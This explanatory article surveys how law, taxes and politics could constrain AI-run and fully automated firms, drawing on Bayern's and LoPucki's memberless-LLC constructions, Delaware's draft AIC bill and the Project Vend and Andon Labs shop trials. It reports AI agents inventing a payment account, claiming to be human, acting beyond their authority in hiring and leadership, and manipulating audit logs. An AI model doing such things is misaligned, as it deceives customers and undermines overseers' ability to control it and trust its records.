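# Political and legal constraints on fully automated production and firms run by AI

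## What a fully automated firm is, and what could constrain it

Courts can order a company to pay for the harm it does, tax offices take part of its profits, local governments grant or refuse it permits, its workers can strike, and the police can close its premises as a last resort. Most of these constraints depend on people, such as directors who want to avoid prison, owners who don't want to lose money, and workers who can walk out. As AI and robots take over more of the work and management, lawyers, economists and AI researchers have begun to ask how well these constraints would work on a company with few or no people in it. The question involves company law, liability, taxation and political theory, and it also arises in places where no state is sovereign, such as outer space and the deep seabed.

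### The battery company

In *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes that technology improves human life, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a very large yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A suburban mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make money, but all these people bring their own purposes to it. Alexander then removes them from the example one at a time.

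A firm could first replace its inventor with a genetic algorithm (a program that varies designs, tests them and keeps the best). Outsiders would then lose someone who understands the product and might warn a regulator if it is dangerous. Next, robots replace the workers, which removes the possibility of a strike, the payroll tax, the witnesses to what happens on the factory floor, and a block of local voters with a stake in the plant. Then an algorithm replaces the chief executive, so if the plant pours solvent into a river, a judge has no manager to question or jail. Alexander points out that each of these replacements could be a good decision on grounds of profit alone, even if no one is trying to escape the law.

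An *AI-run firm* is a company in which AI makes the management decisions, regardless of who owns it or whether people work in it. The battery company became one when it lost its chief executive, and would have done so even if it had kept every worker. A *fully automated firm* has no human workers or managers. It may still have human owners and customers, as the battery company does at this stage.

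Alexander next replaces the shareholders with a venture capital fund controlled by an algorithm. This step needs more care than he gives it, because a fund has investors too. If pensioners invest in the fund, they still have an indirect claim on the battery company's profits, and a tax office that traces the chain of ownership will find them. The company becomes an *unowned firm* only when no human has a claim on its profits or the right to replace its manager. Outsiders then have no human beneficiary to tax or sue, and nobody they can pressure to give the manager different orders.

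The last people removed from Alexander's example are the customers, the soccer mothers. The company now sells its batteries for trucks that carry raw materials, so no consumer remains to boycott it or sue it over a faulty product. One such firm would be unremarkable, since many companies already sell only to other companies. Alexander worries about what would happen if every company operated this way. Algorithm-run banks would lend to algorithm-run companies that supply other algorithm-run companies, and together they would open mines and build roads and factories, with every outward sign of economic growth. He called this an *ascended economy*, an economy of automated companies that no longer has any relation to human purposes.

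In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch used the term *production web* for automated companies that supply one another and need nothing from outside. His smallest model has two companies. One uses steel to make mining robots, which the other uses to produce steel, and they can keep trading whether or not anyone else wants either product.

Alexander labelled the post as speculation, not prediction. He argued that humans should remain the final owners of every chain of companies unless something went wrong by accident, and he expected superintelligent AI to appear in a laboratory before anyone had built an economy around it. The battery company is more useful for sorting constraints than as a forecast. "Automation" here means removing humans from five separate roles, and a constraint that works through workers can disappear while one that works through shareholders remains fully effective.

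### What counts as political constraint

*Political constraint* means the power of people outside a firm to change what it does through law, taxes, votes, protest or force. It differs from technical limits and market pressure, which also restrict firms. Suppose the battery company uses a toxic solvent. If no other solvent works, the company faces a technical limit, which no vote can change. If carmakers switch to a cheaper rival and the company changes its process to cut costs, it is responding to market pressure. If a court bans the solvent, a parliament taxes it, or neighbours block the tanker, the constraint is political. A boycott works through the market, but it is a form of protest because the buyers act together and want different conduct rather than a better price.

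The constraints on a fully automated firm can have opposite effects. Better AI removes technical limits, while market pressure may well push a firm to automate sooner once its rivals have. Neither determines whether a court order still works.

Outsiders can constrain the battery company in six ways. The first is through its legal form, since a state can refuse to register a company or can dissolve it. The second is through its owners, whom a state can tax, fine or prosecute and whom campaigners can shame. The third is through its site and supplies. The plant needs land, grid power and lithium delivered by road, and an official or a supplier can refuse any of these. The fourth is through its profits, because a tax office can take money from a bank account and a court can freeze it. The fifth is through workers and neighbours, who can strike, protest and vote. The sixth is through state force,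 which backs up the other five. Bailiffs can seize the machines, and police can break the locks.

Full automation removes only some of the items on this list. A firm without workers still has neighbours, and even one without owners has a grid connection. It can also hardly buy materials such as lithium without some form of money that a government might try to seize.

Alexander was more pessimistic. His example of a company beyond regulation is a ride-hailing app that takes payment in bitcoin and pays anyone who lends it computing power. He wrote that a government could arrest the programmer, but would have to arrest every driver and passenger to destroy the company. His example describes a firm with almost no physical site fairly well, but it poorly describes a battery plant, which cannot move to another country overnight.

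A second argument in the Slate Star Codex post applies much better to the plant. Companies already look for loopholes in the rules, and a manager far cleverer than the regulators would find more. The political problem of regulating companies would then become the scientific problem of building AI with the right goals, and Alexander considered this a very bad trade.

### Legal persons, limited liability and the LLC

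A *legal person* is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A human being is a *natural person*; a company is the most familiar legal person that is not human. When the battery company rents its site, the company is the tenant, so the lease continues even if the shareholders sell their shares or the chief executive retires. An AI model is not a legal person in the United States, so it cannot own stock or employ staff there, whatever job title its instructions give it.

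*Limited liability* is the rule that owners can lose what they put into a company but do not owe its debts. Suppose shareholders put $10 million into the battery company, a fire at the plant burns down a street of houses, and a court awards the neighbours $30 million. The company sells all its assets for $12 million, which goes to the neighbours. The shareholders lose their $10 million stake, but nobody else has to pay the remaining $18 million.

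Limited liability has exceptions. Judges sometimes hold owners liable if they have abused the company, and a manager who personally commits a wrong can usually be held liable for it, but a fully automated firm has no such manager. Lawyers call a party *judgment-proof* if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause, so the threat of damages does not deter it.

The *limited liability company*, or *LLC*, is a US form that combines this protection with very loose rules about internal organisation. Its owners, known as members, file a short document with a state and then agree among themselves on most other matters, including who manages, who votes and who gets the profits. An LLC does not need the board of directors that a corporation normally must have. This looseness makes the LLC a natural starting point for anyone who wants to put software in charge of a company. A Delaware draft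 bill of June 2026 would go further by creating the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), a company form with an AI agent as its manager.

### Shops with an AI in charge

Nothing like the automated battery company exists yet, only a handful of small shops. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, was involved in all of those described here, so the evidence is narrow. The start-up also has an interest in how autonomous its agents look.

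Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a trial in which the company let one of its Claude models run a small self-service shop from a fridge in its San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers in the office chat program. Andon Labs staff stocked the shop and also acted as its wholesaler, but didn't tell the model that they were the wholesaler.

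Claudius lost money. It did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. It told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and it gave discounts to people who argued for them. Its largest loss came from a craze for metal cubes, which it priced below cost. From 31 March to 1 April, it claimed to be a human who would wear a blue blazer to deliver goods.

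Anthropic's December 2025 report on the second phase of *Project Vend* describes a business that did better than in the first phase. Newer models ran vending machines in San Francisco, New York and London, using a customer database, a record of what each item had cost and a proper web browser. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedure, because the prompts made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

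A second AI agent, made chief executive under the name Seymour Cash, helped less, and the shop may have made money in spite of it. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds.

Some failures in the second phase were legal. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius began negotiating to hire an employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It also had no authority to hire anyone. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive,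 and the people overseeing the project had to take back control.

Each time, a human who knew the rules stepped in. Employees applied the law in this shop, whereas the battery company gets rid of its employees early on. Claudius also couldn't pay for anything itself, so a person checked every purchase. Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support".

Andon Labs began a larger experiment in April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes Andon Market, a physical shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district run by an agent called Luna, with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and a budget of $100,000. The shop sells books, candles, prints and games. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, picked the stock,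 set prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff.

The founders' claims about the store's finances do not match the published figures. In *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, Pena (2026) quoted the co-founder Axel Backlund on 22 April as saying that Luna "is making a profit". A day later, a Bloomberg report carried by Accounting Today, *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, put the loss so far at around $13,000. That month the founders themselves gave Good Morning America figures of about $15,000 spent on stock and $2,000 in sales, with rent as a further expense.

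KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna forecast a profit within three months and that the founders called this unlikely. In September a reporter from the news site SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), found that the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 and that revenue was far below the cost of running the model. The three-year lease costs $270,000, which Andon Labs owes because Luna cannot sign a lease.

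How much of the shop Luna actually runs is open to question, although press coverage and the company present it as fully in charge. PYMNTS titled its article *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, and Fortune (2026) reported that Lukas Petersson, the other founder, speaks of zero human "decision-makers". Luna described itself to Sherwood News as the shop's owner and de facto chief executive. *Andon Labs*, the start-up's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, advertises "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" but also lists a team of eight.

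The one dismissal so far is a good test of these claims. *On Running a Real Business*, a post under Luna's name, answers "technically yes" to whether Luna could fire people. In August 2026 a worker had turned up late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had issued warnings and arranged extra training, but had stopped applying the attendance policy it wrote months before. People at Andon Labs told Luna to look up the policy and then judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended parting ways, and Stan reported that humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

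Andon Labs is also the legal employer of everyone in the shop and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on the model alone. In an interview that Slashdot quotes, one clerk said it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that keeps a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back, because he does not want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for the start-up.

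So Andon Market is at most an AI-run firm, and even that is a generous description, since people still approve important decisions. It is far from fully automated, and it has an owner. Alexander removed the workers before the chief executive, whereas Andon Labs has handed much of the chief executive's job to a language model and kept the workers, because the model can set prices but cannot stack shelves. If other firms do the same, strikes and labour law may still constrain them after they no longer have an accountable manager.

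Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, run by an AI agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini. Human baristas make the coffee. When Daily Sabah published *Meet Mona*, the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left from a budget of over $21,000, though much of the spending went on one-time setup costs. Mona ordered 120 eggs even though the kitchen had no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

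Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit. The online form did not require BankID, the Swedish electronic identity that ties a user to a real person, so a machine could file it. The police sent the first application back for revision because it included a sketch of a street Mona had never seen. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, objected that experiments like this take up the time of officials and suppliers who never agreed to take part, and he wants a human to check any message that affects them.

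In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, an agent that it says can run any company "fully autonomously". Pion is so far a research preview with a waiting list, and Andon Labs has published no results to back the claim.

A small trial has also put AI in the role of customer, the last role from which Alexander removed humans. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold things on behalf of people. One of them bid $3 for 19 ping-pong balls as a present for itself, after a human had given it permission to spend up to $5.

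## Whether existing law lets a company run without people

Luna could not sign the lease on Andon Labs' shop, but a company can sign one through whoever its internal rules put in charge. Since 2014, a few law professors have debated whether those rules can put software in charge with no human behind it. Most of the debate concerns the United States, where each state writes its own company law.

### Human directors

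Corporations are harder to run without people than other kinds of company. Section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, so neither a language model nor another company can serve on the board. British law is less strict, since section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person but lets other companies fill the remaining seats.

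The law professor Lynn LoPucki considers both rules easy to get round. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki 2018) points out that section 141(a) of the Delaware law puts a corporation under a board unless its certificate of incorporation, the founding document, provides otherwise. On this reading, a corporation that abolishes its board has no seats for humans to fill. To test this, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation with a certificate that eliminated the board and gave management to BA 230 LLC, and Delaware's Secretary of State granted the charter. This suggests that the arrangement is allowed, but accepting a filing is not a court ruling on whether it is valid.

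For Britain, LoPucki suggests appointing two companies as directors to outvote the one human. The human could also be a nominee director, someone who sells their services as a director and does what the client asks. This is an established trade, and LoPucki cites a newspaper investigation that found two people who each held more than 4,000 directorships. Company law obliges such directors to act in the company's interest, whatever their clients want. Requiring a human director also gives prosecutors a named person to investigate, but it cannot ensure that this person makes the decisions.

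Companies listed on a stock exchange would be harder to operate without people. Investors expect a board of reputable businesspeople, and US securities law requires anyone who owns more than 5% of the shares to disclose their identity. LoPucki concludes that software could secretly control a listed company only by committing securities fraud.

### Why the LLC is looser

An LLC can operate without a board and, in most states, without annual meetings. Its members' agreement with one another, called the *operating agreement*, is a private contract that they normally don't have to file with the state. Delaware's LLC statute sets a policy of giving such agreements the greatest possible effect. LLC statutes also tend to lack some of the safeguards in corporate law. For example, a Delaware corporation's subsidiary cannot vote the shares it holds in its parent, because the parent's directors could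 use those votes to keep themselves in office. The typical LLC statute has no such ban.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, saw that a contract this flexible could refer to software. In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, Bayern, Burri and colleagues call this the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle", meaning that an operating agreement can adopt the output of any system as the acts of the company. In their example, a program runs an online storage service. It takes customers' payments in cryptocurrency, rents space from large providers such as Amazon and retrieves files on request. If the operating agreement makes the program's orders the company's orders, the company has rented the space, whether or not the program is a legal person.

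### The company whose only member leaves

Bayern's best-known construction is an LLC with no members. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets it out in four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its sole member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as the software determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the machines that the software runs on and any intellectual property in it.
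4. The founder withdraws.

The company now has no owner, and it holds the software that directs it. This makes it an unowned firm, at least if the agreement promises the profits to no one. Bayern also imagines memberless organisations that pay people, such as one that awards grants to anybody who submits a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. Those people would have some claim on the money but no vote.

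The software can be as simple as an escrow program. But it needs a way to hire a lawyer, because a company that fails to answer a lawsuit can lose by default. Bayern suggests that the founder could put a lawyer on retainer before leaving.

The founder's withdrawal is the contested step, since many statutes dissolve an LLC with no members. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model for many states' laws, allows an LLC 90 days without members. New York allows 180 days, or another period set in the operating agreement. Virginia has no default time limit. Bayern argues that the 90-day limit is a default rule, which applies only if the members have not agreed otherwise, so a founder can write a much longer period into the agreement before leaving.

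If a legislature meant the period to give an LLC time to find a new member, an agreement that sets it at 500 years defeats that purpose, and a judge might well refuse to apply it. Even LoPucki, who shares Bayern's view that software can take over an LLC, calls this part of the argument questionable.

Dissolution also doesn't end an LLC immediately. The company still exists while someone winds it up, which means collecting its debts, selling its property and dealing with lawsuits. Bayern notes that this can take years and that people who were never members can do it, so the operating agreement could even give the job to software. But a company being wound up is supposed to close its business, so a battery maker would have to sell its machines rather than keep using them to make batteries.

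### Two companies that own each other

Bayern's other construction avoids leaving a company without members. The founder sets up two LLCs, A and B, as the only member of each, and has both adopt operating agreements that defer to the software. The founder then makes A a member of B and B a member of A, and withdraws from both. Each company still has one member, so a rule that dissolves memberless companies does not apply. LoPucki calls the pair a "dyad" and accepts that it works. He thinks it is probably possible under the LLC law of all or nearly all US states.

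No human can vote in either company. When A needs a decision from its member, B makes it as the software determines. If the same program runs both companies, it can presumably also approve changes to the agreements that put it in charge, unless the founder included a term that prevents this. Bayern's founder could therefore lose control of the company's purpose as well as its daily business.

Circular ownership works less well outside the United States. LoPucki compared eight other jurisdictions, including Germany, Japan, China and the Cayman Islands, and found that all of them require a company to have members or shareholders. Britain and Switzerland prohibit circular ownership. Six of the eight governments can see who owns a company, so an official who checked the records of two companies could notice that they own each other. LoPucki's workaround is to route the ownership through several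 countries that do not collect such records.

German lawyers have argued since 1915 about what happens to a limited company that loses its only member, for example because it inherits its own shares. The prevailing view is that it can exist for a transitional period before it dissolves. One objection to letting it continue is that nobody is left to make decisions for it. Bayern and his co-authors reply that this objection is much weaker if software can make them.

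### Members who cannot interfere

If a court required human members, a founder could stay on as the only one. Critics can fairly say that the founder could then amend the operating agreement at any time. The founder could also take the profits, and the software would be in charge only for as long as the founder allowed.

Bayern's answer is to make the LLC's agreement practically impossible to amend. He imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, strangers around the world whom the founder has paid a small sum to join. Any new business decision or change to the agreement needs the consent of 990 of them. As a precaution, the founder pays 20 members a little more to vote against everything, although 11 would be enough to block any proposal. A less elaborate version has four members who all support the project. They agree that only a unanimous vote can override the software, and they sign contracts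 not to interfere.

Many LLC statutes let a judge dissolve a deadlocked company if a member asks. Bayern replies that judges rarely do so, and that the members could promise in advance not to ask. The arrangement is still much easier to constrain than two LLCs that own each other. A tax office can pursue four known members for tax on their share of the profits, and a court that wants the software overruled can put pressure on them. Both would be much harder if the members were 1,000 strangers.

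### Would courts accept it?

Bayern wrote his 2019 essay largely in reply to Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who doubts that the constructions are legal. One of Scherer's arguments is that an LLC without members would no longer be an LLC, because New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern points out that the same statute lets an LLC go without members for months, and that its definitions apply unless the context requires otherwise. That seems right, but it shows only that a memberless LLC can exist in New York, not how long it can last.

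Scherer also argues that legislators never meant to allow companies without people. Bayern answers with the *shelf company*, an LLC that a lawyer registers without members and keeps until a client needs one. Several statutes deliberately permit these. He adds that single-owner companies were once thought to be an abuse of the law and are now routine. This history is the stronger argument, because a shelf company is meant to get its first owner later, whereas the founder in Bayern's case has left for good. Bayern concedes that the two differ.

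These arguments rest on Scherer's expectation that judges would find the result absurd and refuse to accept it. Bayern asks how the question would ever reach a judge. He imagines a robot-run LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover who owns it and sue. It isn't clear what law the LLC has broken or what the neighbours have lost. There is no obvious remedy either, since returning the house to the seller, who has already been paid, would be unfair. If the LLC were an online service, the judge might have to undo millions of transactions.

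This works well against neighbours who have suffered no harm, but less well against people who have. If a fire at the battery plant burned down their street, the residents could sue the company for damages without asking whether it had any members, and their lawyers would look for the founder. Bayern accepts that a state can regulate, sue or dissolve a software-run LLC like any other. He cites no judgment upholding one, so both sides are predicting what judges would do.

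His last reply is that an operating agreement is private, so a founder could lie about it or invent a member. That is true, but doing so would expose the founder to prosecution for fraud, a risk the lawful constructions were designed to avoid.

Bayern and LoPucki also disagree about whether companies without members are dangerous. In earlier work that LoPucki quotes, Bayern argues that such a company adds little, because a willing human can already let software make all of a company's decisions. LoPucki replies that the human matters even if they rarely intervene. A government can threaten to jail that person, friends and colleagues can shame them, and almost anyone would stop at some point. He adds that software can copy itself into a new company within hours, and he expects the first successful companies without members to be criminal. LoPucki offers no actual case of this, but he has the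 better argument on deterrence, because a person who has handed every decision to software can still take one back if the police contact them.

### The internal affairs doctrine

Bayern needs only one state to accept his constructions, because of the *internal affairs doctrine*. This doctrine says that the law of the state where a company was formed governs its internal workings, such as who its members are, who manages it and how they vote. If a company formed in Virginia opens a shop in Ohio, an Ohio court will normally apply Virginia law to decide who can act for the company. Companies therefore don't have to follow 50 different sets of rules about their own boards.

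Bayern thought that legislatures could easily amend their LLC statutes if they disliked what he had found. LoPucki thinks they couldn't do so effectively. A founder can form a company almost anywhere, do business almost anywhere else, and keep the company law of the place of formation. If one state banned software-run companies, founders would go to another. An existing company could also move by setting up a new company in a friendlier state, transferring its assets to the new company and dissolving itself, all while its factory stayed where it was. States also compete for company registrations and are reluctant to scare them off.

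LoPucki also argues that if ten jurisdictions each have a 90% chance of banning software-run companies, and the software sets up a copy in each, one copy will survive on average. But if the ten decisions are independent, there is about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that all ten jurisdictions adopt the ban, so the software has roughly a 65% chance of keeping at least one copy. Its chances are worse if the bans come in a wave after a scandal.

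The doctrine has limits that weaken LoPucki's conclusion. It covers only a company's inner workings, so Ohio's rules on pollution, wages and fraud apply to everyone who operates there. LoPucki accepts that a state can seize assets within its borders. A state can also bar outside companies from doing business there, as long as it does not obstruct trade between the states. He replies that states generally require outside companies only to register, pay a fee and name someone who can accept legal papers. California applies parts of its own corporate law to companies based mainly there, but rules about shareholder meetings have little effect on a company without shareholders.

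This shows that states have power over companies formed elsewhere but have chosen not to use it. A ban in one state might have very little effect on an online storage service, but a battery plant in that state would be much more exposed, because reorganizing the company under Nevada law wouldn't move the plant.

Officials would also have to find out which companies have no humans in control. When LoPucki wrote, most states did not ask who owned a new company. He describes an experiment in which the political scientist Jason Sharman obtained a Nevada corporation whose documents did not name him. Sharman then opened an account for it at a large US bank using a scan of a driving licence with an old address. In 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, a version of a disclosure bill that LoPucki had given little chance. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed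 in the United States from reporting their owners.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

Several states have legislated on the similar-sounding question of whether an AI can be a legal person. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 enacted laws that deny AI legal personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). By 29 June 2026, at least nine state legislatures had enacted or introduced such measures. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that one worry behind them is that companies could escape responsibility by blaming an AI that counted as a person.

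The later bills had got to very different stages by mid-2026:

| State | Bill | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | HB 3546 | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026 |
| Tennessee | SB 837 | Reports conflict: signed in April 2026, or still pending in June |
| Ohio | HB 469 | Introduced in September 2025; pending in June 2026 |
| Missouri | HB 1746 and HB 2286 | Missouri listed as pending in June 2026 |
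| South Carolina and Washington | Not named | Pending in June 2026 |

LexBlog gives the number of the Oklahoma bill. AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reported that a personhood bill in Tennessee was awaiting the governor's signature on 26 April. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) lists SB 837 among the measures he signed, but The Regulatory Review still described Tennessee's bill as pending two months later.

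A law that only denies AI legal personhood does not affect Bayern's constructions. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 2286*, for example, would forbid government bodies to grant legal personhood to AI, bodies of water, plants, animals or the weather. Bayern's constructions need no such grant, because every LLC is already a legal person and the software remains the LLC's property. The LLC owns the house and signs the contracts, and the software's decisions have legal effect because the operating agreement adopts them.

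To stop this, a legislature has to bar AI from management. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would deny AI systems personhood and also prohibit them from serving as an officer, director, manager "or similar role" in any corporation, partnership or other legal entity. Any such appointment would be void. Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* has much the same ban. An operating agreement that hands every decision to software probably gives it a "similar role", even if the agreement doesn't call it a manager. But a human manager who approves whatever the software recommends would seem to comply.

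### An outside company in Ohio

Suppose another state lets an LLC have an AI as its manager, as Delaware's draft bill for the AIC would, and such a company rents a warehouse in Columbus. A law that only denies legal personhood to AI would not affect the company, because the company, not the AI, is the legal person.

Under HB 469 the lease is in doubt. If the landlord wants to get out of it, their lawyer will argue that the AI's appointment is void in Ohio, so nobody with authority agreed to the lease. The bill covers "any" legal entity, not just those formed in Ohio. The company's lawyer will answer that under the internal affairs doctrine, a company's home state decides who manages it, and this company's home state allows an AI. HB 469 does not address this conflict, so an Ohio judge could apply the ban as written, or could assume that legislators would have mentioned the doctrine if they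 had meant to displace such an old rule. The Constitution may also require Ohio to follow the doctrine. LoPucki notes that Delaware's Supreme Court treats it as constitutionally required, and that the US Supreme Court has come close to doing so.

A win for the landlord could hurt people who dealt with the company in good faith. The bill sets no fine for appointing an AI, so the main consequence is that the appointment has no effect. A supplier who delivered shelves to the warehouse, for example, might be told that nobody had the authority to order them.

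The bill is more likely to apply when the company hurts someone. If its delivery robot runs over a pedestrian in Columbus, Ohio law can apply wherever the company was formed, because the accident is not an internal affair. HB 469 would place responsibility on the "owner or user who directed or employed the AI". It defines an owner as any person or legal entity that creates, controls, deploys or operates an AI system. The company itself fits that definition, so the pedestrian may end up with a claim against an LLC that has little money. A founder who built the system and then withdrew also fits it, but could deny having directed or employed the AI at the time of the accident.

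The bill would let a claimant hold a parent company or other key stakeholders liable in some cases, for instance if someone deliberately gave the LLC too little capital to pay for damage. It is unclear how much this would help against two LLCs that own each other, since each is the other's parent.

All this is still hypothetical in Ohio. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), the state's official summary, lists only one event in the bill's history, its introduction on 23 September 2025.

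### The agent that formed its own company

In 2026 a claim circulated that Manfred, an AI agent of ClawBank, had formed its own company. The paperwork for forming one is simple. Under the model LLC statute, the founding certificate contains little more than the company's name, its address and the name of an agent who can accept legal papers. LoPucki found that registering an LLC in Arizona cost $50. Software can fill in a form like that, as Mona did for its seating permit in Stockholm.

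An AI agent has no legal capacity of its own, so if its signature counts at all, it counts as the act of the person or company the agent was working for. Whether Manfred "formed its own company" in Bayern's sense depends on the operating agreement and the list of members. If ClawBank, a customer or an employee is a member with ordinary powers, that member can overrule the agent or shut the business down, and the company is a normal LLC whose owner used software to register it. The claim would be legally new only if no human or human-owned company remained as a member and the operating agreement bound the company to follow the agent.

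Limited liability protects the new company's members, if it has any, but people who build or use the AI agent can still be liable for their own wrongs. Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). An injured customer would still have to prove the rest of the case and find a defendant with enough money to pay.

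## New company forms for AI, and who pays for the harm they do

Bayern's constructions rely on LLC statutes that legislators wrote with human owners in mind. Delaware officials have now drafted a law that would openly put software in charge of companies. The draft, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June. One of its two main chapters creates the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). The other sets up a temporary trial, which officials call a regulatory sandbox, and people could form AICs only within it. Victims could sue an AIC, and much of the draft deals with the risk that it would not have enough money to pay them.

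### One owner and an AI manager

An AIC has a single member, who owns it, and a manager, which must be an AI agent. The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes its own decisions and pursues set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". The manager runs the business and acts for the company, as a chief executive would. If an AIC loses its manager, the member must appoint another AI agent within 30 days and run the company in the meantime.

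This rules out the simplest of Bayern's ownerless companies. An AIC dissolves if it has no member, and one AIC cannot be the member of another, so two of them cannot own each other. But a Delaware LLC can be the member, and the draft does not require a human to own that LLC, so a founder could try to use an ownerless one. The committee that runs the trial could refuse the application. The applicant must also name an individual as its contact, but that person doesn't have to own any of the business.

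The proposal's main public advocates are John Nay, chief executive of Norm Ai, a start-up that sells AI compliance software, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State. During the trial, an AIC's member would have to be an entity, such as a corporation or LLC. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes the member as "a person or an entity". The chapter on AICs would allow an individual, but the chapter on the trial takes priority. The restriction matters to anyone an AIC injures, because an entity usually has owners with limited liability of their own.

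### Capital, limits and logs

The member must put in enough cash, or securities that convert quickly into cash, to make the AIC "adequately capitalized" and keep it that way. The company must be able to continue as a going concern, have enough capital for its line of business and pay its debts on time. It must also hold a minimum amount of cash, and its total assets must exceed its liabilities by more than that amount. The Secretary of State sets the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. An AIC cannot pay out profits if that would leave it short of capital.

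Some accounts of the AIC describe limits written into its software that the June draft does not require. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's review of the proposal, reports that each AIC's AI must have encoded guardrails and check its planned activities against them. The Innovation Attorney, in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, describes a compliance system that must prove the agent acted within its authority before a contract binds the company. The draft has only a *statement of purpose*, a description of the business that the member files with the state and can amend at any time.

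The committee could make such checks a condition of entry, which would suit Norm Ai, whose business is encoding law and regulation into AI systems. But the draft would allow the limits on an AIC to consist of a paragraph of English that its AI manager is supposed to obey.

The manager must keep a signed record of every action it takes. The official who administers the trial can inspect these records on request, and the company behind the AIC must keep them for two years after its part in the trial ends. State Representative Krista Griffith, a member of the subcommittee that produced the draft, cited attorney review of the logs as a safeguard, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). The June text has no clause on attorney review. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn,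 2026) points out that the text also exempts information collected by the state from disclosure under Delaware's Freedom of Information Act, so journalists and injured outsiders could not obtain the logs through a public records request.

These logs may not be reliable. Fasken mentions recent security incidents in which AI agents manipulated records and audit logs, and asks how anyone can verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence. Under the draft, managers write the records of their own conduct. The draft does not require a separate logging system that they cannot alter, which would be a stronger safeguard.

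### Who may deal with an AIC

Before an AIC deals with another business, it must give that business the owner's name and contact details, its registration number and the date the test should end. It must also explain that the owner has a liability shield and that Delaware does not endorse the test, and say where to complain. Any dispute over the transaction goes to Delaware's Court of Chancery.

During the trial, an AIC can trade only with entities. An AIC running a café like Mona's could buy tomatoes from a wholesaler but could not sell a sandwich to a passer-by. This keeps consumers out of the trial, and a wholesaler that has read the notice can ask for payment in advance. These protections do much less for someone who never chose to deal with the company, such as a pedestrian hit by its delivery van, who would have received no notice.

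Banking is the only lawful business that the draft forbids. The exclusion is narrower than the ban on financial services that Delaware Public Media describes, and the subcommittee has said it would like applicants from financial technology. A reporter for Spotlight Delaware asked the principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run something as risky as a small nuclear power plant. He conceded the point with "fair enough" but said he did not believe a company would do it in the real world.

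### What the AI knows and intends

Fraud and many other wrongs depend on what someone knew or meant to do. A court normally determines this for a company by looking at its people, but an AIC may not have any. The draft therefore presumes that an AI agent and its AIC know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". It also presumes that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent individual would reasonably have foreseen.

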